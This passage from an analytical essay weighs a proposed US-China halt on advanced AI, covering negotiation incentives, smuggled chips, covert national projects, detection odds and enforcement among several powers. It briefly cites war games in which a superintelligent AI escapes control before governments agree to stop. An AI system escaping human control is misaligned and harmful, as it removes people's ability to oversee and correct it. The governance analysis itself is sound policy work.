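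The gap in computing power looks large. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. But a government that plans to be behind for ten years won't necessarily panic about the gap.

Such a government might still like Plan A, which would slow the Americans during the years China needs to catch up and would give China their algorithms. In return, it would have to accept foreign inspectors and a limit on AI, even though it may doubt that AI is so dangerous. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

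One of the scenario's authors replied to the critic that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. This answer works if both sides agree about who is falling behind. But if American leaders expect 60 points from a race and Chinese leaders expect 45, no division of 100 points can satisfy both. Talks could fail because both governments are optimistic, even if a race would be bad for both. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

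Opinions can change quickly in a crisis. Kokotajlo says that in the about 100 war games his group has run, the players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Players risk nothing by making concessions, so the games are weak evidence about governments, but they suggest that governments might agree to a deal only when it is too late to help.

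### A deal can suit China but not its leaders

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Plan A would make the average Chinese citizen much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and the people around him. Xi and his circle would decide whether to sign, so a benefit to the country may not be enough to persuade them.

Another participant answered that the alternative for China's leaders is losing the race to the United States, which would put them in greater danger of being overthrown or killed. That should persuade a leader who expects China to lose, but it won't persuade one who expects China to win or who thinks open research and foreign auditors are a more immediate threat to the Communist Party than American AI.

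### Chips that China itself can't find

Chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both governments want. Kokotajlo imagines Chinese officials admitting that they can't account for some of their chips but insisting that there is no secret project, and American officials not believing them. He says that, for a deal, it matters more whether the Chinese government knows where China's chips are than whether the US government does.

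Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, make up about a third of China's computing power. If the Chinese government searched for them in good faith and found nine-tenths, the equivalent of 66,000 H100s would still be missing. That amount is within the range a researcher at MIRI considers plausible for a covert project under a halt.

Kokotajlo would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them. Either would reduce smuggling, but neither would locate the chips already in China. Before an agreement began, the United States could promise not to punish anyone who declared smuggled chips, which would give their owners less reason to hide them.

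### Which country could hide a project better?

A secret American project would have to stay hidden from journalists and congressional committees, and its employees could resign and talk. A ten-year project would span at least two presidential elections, and a new president might shut it down or expose it. The Chinese government, by contrast, controls the press and can stop researchers from leaving the country.

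Suppose the detection rate is 0.25 a year for an American project and 0.1 for a Chinese one. A ten-year project would have an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden in the United States and a 37 per cent chance in China. If finishing always brings victory, the agreement deters the American government unless it values victory at more than about 11 times the penalty for being caught, and the Chinese government unless it values victory at more than 1.7 times the penalty.

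The more open country is easier to deter but harder to reassure, because it knows less about its rival than its rival knows about it. In a trust dilemma, where each side complies only if it expects the other to, that could be enough to make the United States cheat first. To fix this, China would have to accept more inspections than the United States, but Friedman thinks China's political system is much less suited than America's to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

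American openness has limits, however. The United States flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. The National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which collected data from internet companies, ran for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. Both cases show that a democracy can keep a large secret for years, although neither programme had to evade inspectors under a treaty.

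The United States also has far more chips than China, which makes it easier to hide a project there. If it has 80 per cent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents when the agreement begins, a hidden project with 500,000 would use only 0.3 per cent of the American stock, compared with about 3 per cent of China's. If inspectors failed to account for 1 per cent of each country's chips, 1.6 million would be unaccounted for in the United States and 160,000 in China.

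An agreement that allows both countries the same percentage error therefore lets the United States hide a project ten times as large as the other country could. To limit each country to 160,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.9 per cent of American chips. This might be feasible, because most of those chips belong to big companies that keep good records, and the government would need those companies' help to hide them.

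China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so the 700 megawatts that half a million H100s need would be easier to hide there among the power used by factories. It isn't obvious which country could hide the larger project, because the American government could probably collect the chips more easily but the Chinese government could probably keep the secret for longer.

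### Countries outside the agreement

Even if both powers complied, someone else could build superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the halt agreement, argues that a coalition can prevent this without every country joining, because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three Korean and American companies supply most of the memory these chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply an outsider, it would have almost no chance of making advanced chips itself, and the ones it already had would wear out.

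The coalition would also stop outsiders from renting its chips over the internet, and would ban its citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face the same escalating sanctions and attacks as a member that cheated.

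This works only if the countries with many chips join early, as the MIRI team acknowledges. On Davidson's figures, countries other than the United States and China hold 12 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal, or about 24 million H100-equivalents. If the countries that own nine-tenths of these chips joined, 2.4 million would remain outside, more than the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have. At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, about 840,000 would still work after ten years. They would probably belong to several countries, none of which would have to hide them.

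Outsiders can also weaken the agreement without trying to build superintelligence. A member could move its secret project to a country that inspectors can't enter, as North Korea helped Syria build its hidden reactor. Outsiders could discover better algorithms that reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. They could also sell cheaper AI by skipping safety measures, and companies in member countries would then lobby their governments to leave.

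The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is not an encouraging example, since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, but the MIRI team believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. A coalition would therefore have to stop every attempt to build one, which makes controlling chips much more important than being able to impose sanctions.

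A member that leaves would be more dangerous than a country that never joined, because it might have far more chips. The halt agreement would require it to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other dangerous assets. A small country might obey, but the United States or China could refuse, and the other members would have to decide whether to attack.

### The price of other countries' help

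Plan A also begins with the United States and China but brings in other countries within a year or two. Kokotajlo expects the group, called the Consortium, to include every country with a significant AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Many would have good reason to join, because they have little chance of winning a race and would be at the mercy of whoever won.

They could still demand major concessions. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Friedman also complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia, which would host the vulnerable data centres, merely as convenient locations. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of objection that other countries could host the data centres instead, and that a country like Mongolia might welcome the chance to see inside them or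 own some of them. That is plausible for one or two hosts, but less reassuring about Taiwan or the Netherlands, which would be hard to replace.

### Enforcement with three or more powers

With only two powers, each can threaten to destroy the other's data centres. Davidson asks what would happen if Europe caught up. Some of its data centres would presumably be within America's reach and the rest within China's. The United States could then no longer stop a European project by itself, and would have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States couldn't stop them.

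Destroying only half of Europe's chips would achieve very little. On the earlier estimates of how much extra chips speed up an intelligence explosion, it would slow Europe down by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, so a two-week explosion would take about three weeks.

The governments could put all of Europe's data centres where both the United States and China could reach them. Either country could then stop a European breakout without the other's help, but Europe would be vulnerable to two rivals instead of one.

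The encrypted "continue" messages that keep chips running raise the same problem. If a country's chips need messages from every other power, any one power can stop a cheat, but it can also shut off an innocent country's chips by mistake or for blackmail. With five other powers, each with a 2 per cent chance of doing this in a given year, an innocent country would face about a 10 per cent chance each year of having its chips shut off. If a message from any one power is enough to keep the chips running, a cheat needs only one accomplice.

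Each power may also be less willing to act when there are more of them. Suppose that a country loses 10 units by punishing a cheat, and that every country gains 15 if any of them stops the cheat this way. A single enforcer will act. With two, each would rather the other did it, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If the countries decide at the same time and use the same strategy, the chance that at least one acts is 56 per cent with two potential enforcers and 46 per cent with three. It would help to name in advance the country that must respond to each kind of violation, and to make the others share the burden.

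However, extra members would bring more intelligence agencies, more places for a whistleblower to go and more countries to join in sanctions. If five additional countries each added 0.02 to the annual detection rate, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, a ten-year project's chance of staying hidden would fall from 14 to 5 per cent. A larger agreement may be better at finding covert projects but worse at stopping them unless its members have already agreed on who will act.
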